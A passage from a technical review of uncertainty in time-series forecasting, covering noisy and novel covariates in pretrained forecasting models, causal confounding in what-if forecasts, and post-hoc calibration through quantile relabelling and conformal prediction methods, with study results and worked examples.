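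| Model | No future covariates | Exact | 0.5 units of noise | 1 unit | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 604 | 550 | 618 | 733 | 1,267 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 | 866 |
| TimesNet | 698 | 549 | 555 | 572 | 846 |

With one unit of noise in the future covariates, Chronos-2 did worse than with no future covariates, even after fine-tuning. A forecaster that accounted for the noise level would not do worse, because it could ignore the covariates.

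Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that TimesNet resists noise because it represents a series through its main cycles, though they did not test this explanation. Their noise was independent from hour to hour, so a network that smooths over time can average much of it out. Real weather forecasts tend to be too warm or too cold for hours at a stretch, so smoothing would remove less of their error. The study measured only the error of point forecasts, so it does not show whether the intervals widened with the noise.

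### Restoring the missing width

One remedy is to train on the covariate forecasts that were available at the time instead of the values that later occurred. The network then learns a spread that includes the errors in those forecasts. Another is to keep a network trained on realised values and run it on many covariate scenarios. The table compares the two remedies in the earlier example, where the target equals the covariate plus noise.

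| Method | 80% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on realised values, one predicted value | ±0.64 | 43% |
| Network trained on past forecasts, one predicted value | ±1.43 | 80% |
| Network trained on realised values, many scenarios | ±1.43 | 80% |
| Network trained on past forecasts, many scenarios | ±1.92 | 91% |

Either remedy makes the interval 2.24 times as wide, which is what calibration requires here. Using both counts the covariate's uncertainty twice.

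Training on past forecasts requires an archive that records when each forecast was issued. Pütz, Glavas and colleagues (2026) note in *SLiDE* that a value predicted two steps ahead can differ from both the realised value and the update issued one step later. An archive that keeps only the latest update would make the covariate look more reliable than it was. The electricity-price networks of Marcjasz and colleagues avoid the problem by using demand and wind forecasts as inputs.

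Choi and colleagues' simulation gives a rough idea of how much wider the intervals become, although it used degraded covariates instead of real forecasts. When Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and t0 were given the unrelated series for both past and future, their intervals were 21% to 34% wider than when they were given it for the future alone, and their coverage was 79% to 80% instead of 45% to 54%.

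Scenarios need no archive, but they need a realistic distribution of covariate paths and one model run per path. Using nine paths instead of 100 cuts computation by about 90%, but on wind power it lowered TiRex-2's coverage from 80% to 72%. Scenarios may have to restore a lot of width to median-path intervals. On wind power, the direct intervals were 2 to 9 times as wide as the median-path intervals, depending on the model.

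If the only covariate forecast comes from the same model and histories, the direct forecast is the simpler choice. It had higher coverage than trajectories in 14 of the 15 cases and takes one run. Scenarios are more useful when the covariate forecast adds outside information, as a weather service's forecast does.

*Exogenous Dropout* (Hu and Ai, 2026) tests a method that protects the point forecast by training the network to forecast with some covariates missing. At each training step, the method sets each covariate to zero with probability 0.3 over the whole context and horizon, and divides the remaining covariates by 0.7 to keep the average size the same.

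Hu and Ai corrupted the covariates of five electricity markets at test time by adding noise as large as each covariate's variation, shifting the covariates by 3 to 24 hours, or removing them all. The table shows the change in squared error relative to PatchTST, which used only past prices. DAG is a network that learns correlations between the covariates and the target.

| Model and dropout rate | Clean | Noisy | Shifted | Missing |
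|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, none | −28% | +32% | +25% | +24% |
| DAG, 0.3 | −26% | +3% | −8% | −4% |
| DAG, 0.7 | −22% | −6% | −14% | −10% |
| TimeXer, none | −18% | +34% | +19% | +28% |
| TimeXer, 0.3 | −17% | +25% | +7% | +13% |

Dropout prevented most of DAG's loss of accuracy under noise, but slightly reduced its accuracy with clean covariates. DAG with dropout also beat a network that Hu and Ai had designed to limit the influence of covariates. The comparison with PatchTST is flawed because part of each figure reflects a difference between the networks. At a dropout rate of 0.7, DAG was 10% better than PatchTST even with every covariate missing. On weather data, dropout made DAG worse with both clean and shifted covariates.

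The networks minimised squared error and returned point forecasts, so the experiments do not show how dropout affects intervals. A linear model gives some indication. With independent covariates, dropout at rate p shrinks each learned response to 1 − p of its true size and adds p times the variance explained by the covariates to the residual variance. A model that learned one constant spread would therefore widen its intervals according to the dropout rate, however accurate the covariates were. A flexible network might instead learn to recognise the zeros and widen its intervals only when a covariate is missing. It would still be overconfident when a covariate is present but wrong.

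### Values absent from the history

A covariate can be known exactly and still be unfamiliar. A shop that has never discounted by more than 20% can plan a 40% discount, and its past sales contain no example of the effect. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, built a benchmark of 88,476 series around such cases and published it in November. They compare the future values of each treatment covariate, meaning one that represents an action or exposure expected to affect the target, with its past values in the same series. The benchmark has three kinds of novelty:

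- Out of support: a number leaves its past range, such as a higher dose of a familiar drug.
- Policy switch: a new kind of treatment follows a different one.
- Policy onset: a treatment begins after a history with none.

Pan and colleagues tested six foundation models, without further training, on series from a tumour-growth simulator, German river gauges, intensive-care records, and a simulation built on those records. In 52 of 54 comparisons, the same model had a higher point error on the same dataset when covariate values were unfamiliar than when they were familiar. The table gives the error relative to the typical step-to-step change in the history.

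| Series | Future treatment values | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | Upstream flow in or near its past range | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| River flow | Moderately outside the range | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| River flow | Far outside the range | 5.41 | 7.85 |
| Tumour size | Familiar treatment and dose | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Tumour size | Familiar treatment, new dose | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tumour size | New kind of treatment | 1.92 | 2.16 |
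| Tumour size | First treatment | 30.83 | 27.39 |

Only part of the increase is due to the models. An untreated patient's record cannot show how the tumour will respond to radiotherapy, and extreme upstream flows come with large downstream changes that are hard for any method to forecast. The scale also exaggerates errors after a calm history, because the typical change there is small. Pan and colleagues propose retrieving other series in which the new treatment occurred, which would supply the missing evidence.

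CovNovBench scores the median forecast and the predicted direction of change but not the intervals. It therefore cannot show whether the models widened their intervals when the treatment was new, as Chronos-2 did for the promotion that never ended.

A simple regression shows how much prediction intervals should widen. Suppose the ice cream shop has tried discounts between 0% and 20%, averaging 10%. It estimates that each extra percentage point of discount sells one more tub, with a standard error of 0.3, and daily noise has a standard deviation of 10 tubs. Uncertainty about the slope contributes a standard deviation of 3 tubs at a 20% discount and 9 tubs at 40%. Combined with the noise, this gives an 80% interval of ±13.4 tubs at 20% and ±17.2 tubs at 40%. The wider interval still assumes that the effect stays linear beyond 20%, which the shop's data cannot confirm.

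A network's structure can help with extrapolation. SLiDE updates its hidden state with the same linear rule at every step and adds a term computed jointly from all of that step's covariates. On German electricity prices with inputs outside the training range, Pütz and colleagues report that SLiDE's squared error was 20% lower than the baselines'. SLiDE returns point forecasts, so this experiment didn't test prediction intervals either.

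### Planned actions and causal effects

A network can forecast sales on promotion days accurately without correctly estimating how many of those sales the promotions cause. Suppose a promotion adds 20 tubs to a day's sales and hot weather adds 30. The shop runs promotions on half of all days, and 80% of promotion days are hot, compared with 20% of other days. Promotion days then sell 20 + 30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 38 more tubs on average. A network trained on sales and promotions but not weather will correctly forecast this difference as long as the owner keeps choosing promotion days the same way. If the owner starts choosing them at random, the forecasts will be on average 9 tubs too high on promotion days and 9 too low on other days.

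Past calibration can't reveal this error, because the forecasts could have had perfect coverage for years on the days the owner used to choose.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, proves that this is the default for models trained on passively observed data. If a user changes a future covariate and compares the two forecasts, an ideal observational forecaster returns

difference between forecasts = effect of the action + confounding term

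The confounding term comes from common causes such as the weather. It vanishes if the forecaster uses enough information about them, for example a weather forecast for the same days.

Bai then checked whether real models use such information. In his simulations, a hidden variable drives both the control and the outcome, and the true effect of the control is 1. He compared each model's response after a history in which the hidden variable drove the control with its response after one in which the control varied independently. A model that estimates the causal effect would respond equally in both cases, so the gap would be 0.

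| Model | Average gap, common cause hidden | Average gap, its past and future values supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with a covariate regression | 0.95 | 0.78 |

When the common cause was hidden, no forecaster could reliably separate the effect from the association. Once Bai supplied the common cause, an ordinary regression that included it closed the gap, but none of the four models did. Models can also respond too weakly, as pretrained models did by a factor of 2 to 5 on two physical systems whose controls were set at random.

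More training can reduce the problem. Bai continued training on 3,000 synthetic series that included interventions, mixed with series like those used in the original pretraining. This cut the gap by 52% to 61% but raised ordinary forecast error by 1% to 3%. He measured only the responses of median forecasts, so he did not test whether the intervals around a what-if forecast cover the outcomes of the action.

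## Correcting the intervals after training

A user who cannot retrain a forecaster can still correct its future forecasts by comparing its past forecasts with the outcomes. Quantile relabelling changes the probabilities attached to a network's quantiles, and conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the size of past errors. Neither method adds information to the forecast, and both work only if future errors resemble past ones.

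### Relabelling the quantiles

Relabelling takes four steps:

1. Set aside some past forecasts and their outcomes.
2. For each level t, compute the share of outcomes at or below the predicted t-quantile, pooled over all forecast steps. These shares form the coverage curve.
3. For each level τ that a user wants, find the level g(τ) at which the curve reaches τ.
4. In new forecasts, use the predicted g(τ)-quantile as the τ-quantile.

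Suppose 82% of the ice cream shop's past demand values fell below the predicted 0.9 quantile and 90% fell below the predicted 0.95 quantile. Then g(0.9) = 0.95. If Saturday's forecast has a 0.9 quantile of 120 tubs and a 0.95 quantile of 126 tubs, the corrected 0.9 quantile is 126 tubs.

The methods differ in how they estimate the coverage curve. Isotonic regression fits the closest curve that never decreases. The kernel method replaces each outcome's PIT value with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with only a few parameters. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, the three gave similar results at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and Platt scaling did best further out in the tails. Performance in the tails matters for an overconfident network that returns only those nine levels, because even its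 corrected 0.9 quantile lies beyond the highest quantile it predicts.

The researchers proved that a single map g can eliminate the pooled calibration error if the coverage curve is continuous. But no such map can reduce the horizon-wise error below half the horizon gap (the horizon-wise error minus the pooled error).

The floor exists because a map moves coverage in the same direction at every step. In the earlier example, a 0.9 quantile has 97% coverage at step 1 and 83% at step 8, so its horizon gap is 0.07 and the floor is 0.035. Lowering the quantile reduces the error at step 1 but increases it at step 8, and raising it does the reverse. At best, the map removes the whole error at one step and barely changes the other, leaving an average error of 0.035. The researchers also constructed cases in which every map that removes the pooled error raises the quantile-conditioned error (QCE)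 by almost 0.5.

They then tested relabelling on 14 foundation models and 42 dataset configurations. They fitted each map on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and measured calibration on the later ones. The table shows how much isotonic regression changed each error.

| Model | Pooled PCE | Horizon-wise PCE | QCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5-Base | −62% | −39% | −32% |
| Sundial-Base | −58% | −39% | −34% |
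| TimesFM-2.5 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Chronos-2 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
| TiRex | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Moirai-Large | −12% | −1% | −2% |
| All 14 models | −37% | −19% | −15% |

Relabelling helps most where a model is wrong in the same direction everywhere. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, it raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. The horizon-wise error fell in 62% of the model and dataset pairs, so relabelling has a fair chance of making an already well-calibrated model worse.

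The correction hardly changed errors that depend on the forecast itself. Moirai-Small's predicted pollution peaks and Chronos-T5-Small's predicted traffic jams were still too extreme afterward.

The timing of the calibration data also matters. When the researchers drew the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, isotonic regression cut the pooled error by 67% instead of 37%. The gap suggests how much the miscalibration changed over time. A forecaster in daily use can calibrate only on past data.

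### Split conformal prediction

Relabelling relies on the network's own quantiles. Conformal prediction can also put an interval around a single-number forecast. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows, where α is the allowed miss rate (0.1 for a 90% interval):

1. Set aside m past cases that the forecaster did not train on.
2. Compute the size of each forecast error on those cases.
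3. Sort the errors and take the one at rank (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add this value to each new forecast and subtract it to get the interval.

With 19 past errors and a 90% target, the interval's half-width is the 18th smallest absolute error, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 17 tubs and the forecast is 100, the interval runs from 83 to 117.

The guarantee requires the 20 errors, 19 old and one new, to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20 = 90%. This holds for any forecaster and any error distribution, provided there are no ties. A worse forecaster has wider intervals but the same coverage. A 99% interval needs at least 99 past errors, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of past errors and the interval is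 infinite.

The basic method gives every day an interval of the same width, in calm and volatile periods alike. Conformalized quantile regression starts from the network's own interval. It scores each outcome by its distance from the nearer end of that interval, counted as positive outside the interval and negative inside. For an interval from 80 to 120 tubs, demand of 126 scores 6 and demand of 110 scores −10. The method then moves both ends outward by the score at the required rank, or inward if that score is negative. Days with wider intervals from the network still have wider intervals after this correction.

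Time series violate exchangeability in two ways. Neighbouring errors resemble each other, and the distribution of errors changes.

Dependence between neighbouring errors often does little harm to coverage on its own. If the errors all follow the same distribution and the record is long, the quantile of past errors is close to the true quantile, whatever their order. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, bound the coverage lost through dependence with a "switch coefficient", which measures how far the series departs from exchangeability. Their bound cannot be improved for the class of stationary series whose dependence fades over time.

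Dependence between observations makes observed coverage harder to interpret, because 100 consecutive days contain less evidence than 100 independent ones. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) gives a standard error for observed coverage, computed from blocks of consecutive observations, so that a user can test whether a shortfall is larger than chance would explain.

Coverage falls much further when the distribution changes. In *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, Oancea (2026) simulated series with several kinds of change. Split conformal 90% intervals covered 90% of outcomes when nothing changed, 52% after an abrupt shift and 42% when the relation between inputs and outcomes drifted.

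Mai and Kang (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, found a smaller drop in coverage on real data when forecasting enrolment in Vietnamese degree programmes. A variant of the method that accounts for similarities between programmes at the same university covered 89.3% of outcomes in 2024 but 74.6% in 2025, after a reform merged the separate admission rounds into one. The share of programmes that filled their quota exactly fell from 62.8% to 10.4%, so errors from before the reform were a poor guide to those after it.

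The calibration errors must also come from forecasts made under the same conditions as the next one. If a user calibrates with measured temperatures but then supplies predicted ones, the intervals will be too narrow. Chronos-2's intervals were also too narrow in Choi and colleagues' simulation when a covariate became unreliable after the cutoff.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability and used feedback instead. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), keeps a working miss rate α(t) and builds each interval from the 1 − α(t) quantile of past errors. After each outcome it updates

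α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t))

where err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate and widens the next interval. A covered outcome raises it slightly and narrows the next interval.

The table shows five days at the ice cream shop with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. For simplicity, the past errors keep the same normal distribution throughout, with a standard deviation of 10 tubs.

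| Day | Working miss rate | Interval | Forecast error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | ±16.4 | 5 | covered |
| 2 | 0.105 | ±16.2 | 20 | missed |
| 3 | 0.060 | ±18.8 | 25 | missed |
| 4 | 0.015 | ±24.3 | 30 | missed |
| 5 | −0.030 | infinite | 8 | covered |

After three misses the working rate is below zero. This puts the coverage target above 100%, so the interval becomes infinite. A rate of exactly zero also gives an infinite interval here, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. Each covered day adds 0.005 to the rate, so the interval stays infinite from day 5 to day 11, even if the heatwave that caused the misses ended on day 4.

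Infinite intervals are also the reason the method works in the long run. They cannot miss, so the working rate always climbs back and never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. A miss lowers the rate by 0.9γ and a covered outcome raises it by 0.1γ. If the rate stays within fixed limits, misses must make up about one outcome in ten. Gibbs and Candès turn this into a bound that holds for every possible series:

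|share of misses over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With a starting rate of 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps, the bound still allows a miss rate of 28%. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 steps, or about 50 years of daily data. These figures are for the worst case, and the method usually does much better.

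Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference on the daily volatility of 12 US stocks, using forecasts from a GARCH model. The coverage of the 90% intervals, measured over 500-day windows, stayed within the range that chance would produce. They show results for four stocks, chosen because a version without updates clearly failed on them. Its coverage strayed far from 90%, most visibly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis.

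Individual intervals can be arbitrarily bad even when average coverage is correct. A method that returned an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage but would be useless. According to *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025), guaranteeing coverage at each moment is very difficult without exchangeability, so recent methods aim for long-run coverage.

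The step size γ controls how much ACI widens the interval after a miss. With γ = 0.005, the three misses in the table would have widened it only from ±16.4 to ±17.1, which is stable but slow. In simulations, *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) found far more infinite intervals at γ = 0.05 than at 0.01. In one setting, the larger step produced 562 of them. The smaller step's finite interval missed the outcome in only 53 of those cases, so the rest of the infinite intervals were unnecessary.

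Later versions run several step sizes at once and give more weight to those that have recently worked well. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès derive bounds for coverage over short periods without needing to know the size of the change in advance, though they assume that the errors have a reasonably smooth distribution.

### EnbPI, conformal PID and longer horizons

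EnbPI avoids setting data aside by training an ensemble on random resamples of the history and measuring each past error using only the members that did not train on that case. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes how it then keeps a fixed-length window of errors, replacing the oldest as each new one arrives. EnbPI's coverage is approximately right if the errors keep the same distribution and depend less on each other the further apart they are in time. The resampling is less useful for a pretrained model, which does not train on the user's data.

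Conformal PID control adjusts the width directly, with three terms borrowed from the controllers used in engineering:

- **Proportional.** The width rises after a miss and falls after a covered outcome. With a step of 2 tubs and a 90% target, a miss adds 1.8 tubs and a covered day subtracts 0.2. This term alone is quantile tracking, the method that Cho and Matteson compared with their GARCH correction.
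- **Integral.** If misses have piled up over the whole record, a further correction pushes the width up. If there have been too few, it pushes the width down.
- **Derivative.** A separate model forecasts the next error from patterns in past ones. If there are no such patterns, this term only adds noise.

Because the width itself moves, a few misses do not make the interval infinite.

Corrections to forecasts several steps ahead are delayed, because the error of a 14-day-ahead forecast is known only 14 days later. Wang and Hyndman extend conformal PID by tracking a separate width for each step and using only the errors known at the time. Separate widths also avoid the floor that limits a single relabelling map. Their second method, AcMCP, predicts the error at one step partly from the errors at earlier steps, because errors at different steps of the same forecast are correlated.

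For both methods, long-run coverage at every step is at least the nominal level, however the series changes. This result applies to each step separately, not to a whole path. On simulated data, electricity demand and spending on eating out, AcMCP often gave narrower intervals than the extended PID method with similar coverage, especially at longer horizons. It did not always beat an adaptive method whose step size Wang and Hyndman had tuned on the test data, which forecasters cannot do in practice.

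### Breaks with a known date

Feedback methods adjust to a break only after their intervals miss. If the correct half-width jumps from 16 to 40 tubs, the proportional rule with a step of 2 needs at least 14 misses to catch up. But the dates of many breaks, such as changes in market rules, are known in advance.

On 1 October 2021, Australia's electricity market began settling trades every five minutes. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied how a forecaster can use that date. A 90% interval whose width was fixed using errors from before the change contained the actual value on only 51.5% of the next 400 days.

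Li separates two aims. A trader bidding for tomorrow needs the next interval to have a 90% chance of containing the price. An auditor looking back at a finished quarter needs about 10% of that quarter's outcomes to have fallen outside. Each aim calls for its own restart on the announced date:

- **Restarted quantile.** Discard all errors from before the break and set the width from the errors since then. The first two intervals are infinite. If the new errors are independent, the gap between the next interval's coverage and 90% shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n errors, and no method that knows the date can do better in the worst case.
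- **Restarted ACI.** Move the width to the quantile of all errors seen so far, then take larger steps for a while. If the errors are bounded, the miss rate of a finished period approaches its target in proportion to 1/n.

The table gives average gaps in simulations where the mean of the series jumps by 5 standard deviations of the noise for the first measure and 2 for the second.

| Method | Gap in the 50th interval's coverage | Gap in the miss rate over 50 forecasts |
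|---|---|---|
| Restarted quantile | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Restarted ACI | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| ACI without restart | 0.081 | 0.032 |

With independent outcomes, the miss rate of perfect 90% intervals over 50 forecasts would typically differ from 0.10 by about 0.033 through chance alone. ACI's gap of 0.008 is smaller because each miss makes the next one less likely. A miss rate very close to 0.10 is therefore weak evidence that the next interval is sound.

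Restarting is worthwhile only after a large break. Li also restarted at each of 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, which usually have little effect on how Treasury yields behave. Ten days after a decision, the restarted quantile's gap was 0.128, against 0.068 to 0.088 for five methods that ignored the dates, because restarting had discarded useful history. Of nine real breaks, only the Australian one was large enough for restarted ACI to show a detectable gain.

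Even there, no method produced a reliable next interval. The best method's coverage at the 50th forecast was off by 0.453 when measured over the 351 days that followed. The gap would have been far smaller with 49 errors from a stable process, which suggests that prices kept changing after the reform. The new rule alone therefore probably does not explain the 51.5% coverage.

### Weighting past errors by regime

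When there is no announced date, a forecaster can try to recognise which past periods resemble the present. Oancea does this by giving each past error a weight, the product of four factors:

- how recent the error is
- how typical its conditions are of recent conditions
- how close its inputs are to today's
- how likely it is that the series was in the same regime, such as an expansion or a recession

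The interval's width is a weighted quantile of past errors, scaled by a forecast of the current spread. A version of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) then adjusts the miss rate used to choose the quantile.

One study compared a method called DRACP with six others on 48 economic series, including inflation in the 27 EU countries, US economic activity and daily financial prices. All seven methods used the same point forecasts. FACI runs ACI with several step sizes, SAOCP combines trackers that start at different times, and rolling conformal uses only the latest errors. The ranks run from 1 to 7, with 1 for the narrowest intervals or the best interval score.

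| Method | Average coverage of 90% intervals | Lowest coverage on any series | Width rank | Interval score rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACP | 89.0% | 80.7% | 5.60 | 3.10 |
| FACI | 88.3% | 80.8% | 3.92 | 2.73 |
| ACI | 88.4% | 79.5% | 5.52 | 4.38 |
| SAOCP | 86.8% | 75.0% | 3.52 | 2.19 |
| Rolling conformal | 84.1% | 65.5% | 3.44 | 5.52 |
| Conformal PID | 82.5% | 65.5% | 3.94 | 4.52 |
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 2.06 | 5.56 |

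DRACP's coverage was the closest to 90%, but its intervals were among the widest. SAOCP's intervals were about a fifth narrower and had the better interval score on 39 of the 48 series, but their coverage fell below 85% on 20 series, compared with 10 for DRACP. Oancea recommends DRACP to institutions such as central banks, which outsiders judge by whether their intervals achieve the published coverage level.

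FACI's results weaken the case for that choice. FACI covered its worst series as well as DRACP did, its intervals were usually narrower, and the difference in calibration between the two was not statistically significant. The regime weights also contributed little. Removing them worsened the interval score by 0.7%, whereas removing the ACI step worsened it by 11.8% and removing the spread forecast by 11.9%. The 48 series are not independent tests, since 28 of them are European inflation rates that all include the surge of 2021 to 2023.

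All the adaptive methods got worse at longer horizons. Twelve steps ahead, coverage was 84.2% for DRACP, 82.2% for FACI and 78.6% for SAOCP. Plain split conformal had the best interval score at that horizon. By the time a 12-month-ahead error is known, the conditions that caused it may have passed. At long horizons DRACP also returned infinite intervals, on up to 17% of forecasts for one series. The average scores exclude these intervals.

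### Conformal intervals around foundation models

Split conformal prediction cannot use the same data for training and calibration, so the more history a classical model is trained on, the less is left for calibration. A pretrained model needs only a context from that history, and the rest can be used for calibration.

Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, tested how much this helps by putting split conformal intervals around several models' point forecasts of hourly electricity data from Texas, using either a year or three months of history. None of the foundation models had seen the data in training. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, used 80% of the history for training and 20% for calibration. The statistical ensemble averages three classical methods, and the seasonal naive method repeats the previous day. The table shows results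 for 90% intervals over the next 24 hours, with widths relative to those for a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Model | Coverage, one year | Width, one year | Coverage, three months | Width, three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 86.3% | 0.27 | 91.3% | 0.31 |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 89.8% | 0.29 | 90.0% | 0.34 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 89.4% | 0.32 |
| LightGBM | 89.0% | 0.37 | 89.0% | 0.43 |
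| Statistical ensemble | – | – | 87.9% | 0.80 |
| Seasonal naive | 91.7% | 0.46 | 79.2% | 0.88 |

With three months of history, Chronos-Bolt's intervals were 27% narrower than LightGBM's and covered slightly more outcomes, mainly because its point error was 55% of LightGBM's. Achour and colleagues also credit its larger calibration set, of 1,720 hours against about 400. With a year of history, the foundation models had nearly five times as many errors to calibrate on, but the coverage of two of the three fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. Additional errors help only if they resemble the errors of the forecasts being calibrated, and errors from other seasons may not.

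The advantage was smaller on other data. On monthly business series with only 66 values each, forecast nine months ahead, TimesFM 1.0's intervals covered 87.8% of the actual values at a relative width of 0.88, and the statistical ensemble's intervals covered 84.5% at 0.80. On weekly data forecast 12 weeks ahead, Chronos-Bolt's intervals covered only 83.3%.

These comparisons have several limitations. The electricity results rest on 20 test periods, so differences of a few points in coverage may be chance. LightGBM ran with its default settings. Achour and colleagues used one width for every step of the horizon, which tends to make the early steps too wide and the late ones too narrow. They also discarded the quantiles that some models provide, so their study does not test whether conformal correction improves on a foundation model's own intervals. Those intervals can score well. In the simulations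 of Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3's uncorrected 80% intervals had the best interval score in 22 of 36 combinations of process and context length.

Newer conformal methods remain largely untested on foundation models. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists three that researchers have tested only on other forecasters. The first combines a rolling calibration window with an ACI-like update, the second moves the centre of the interval to correct a persistent bias, and the third, JANET, builds a joint region for the whole forecast path.
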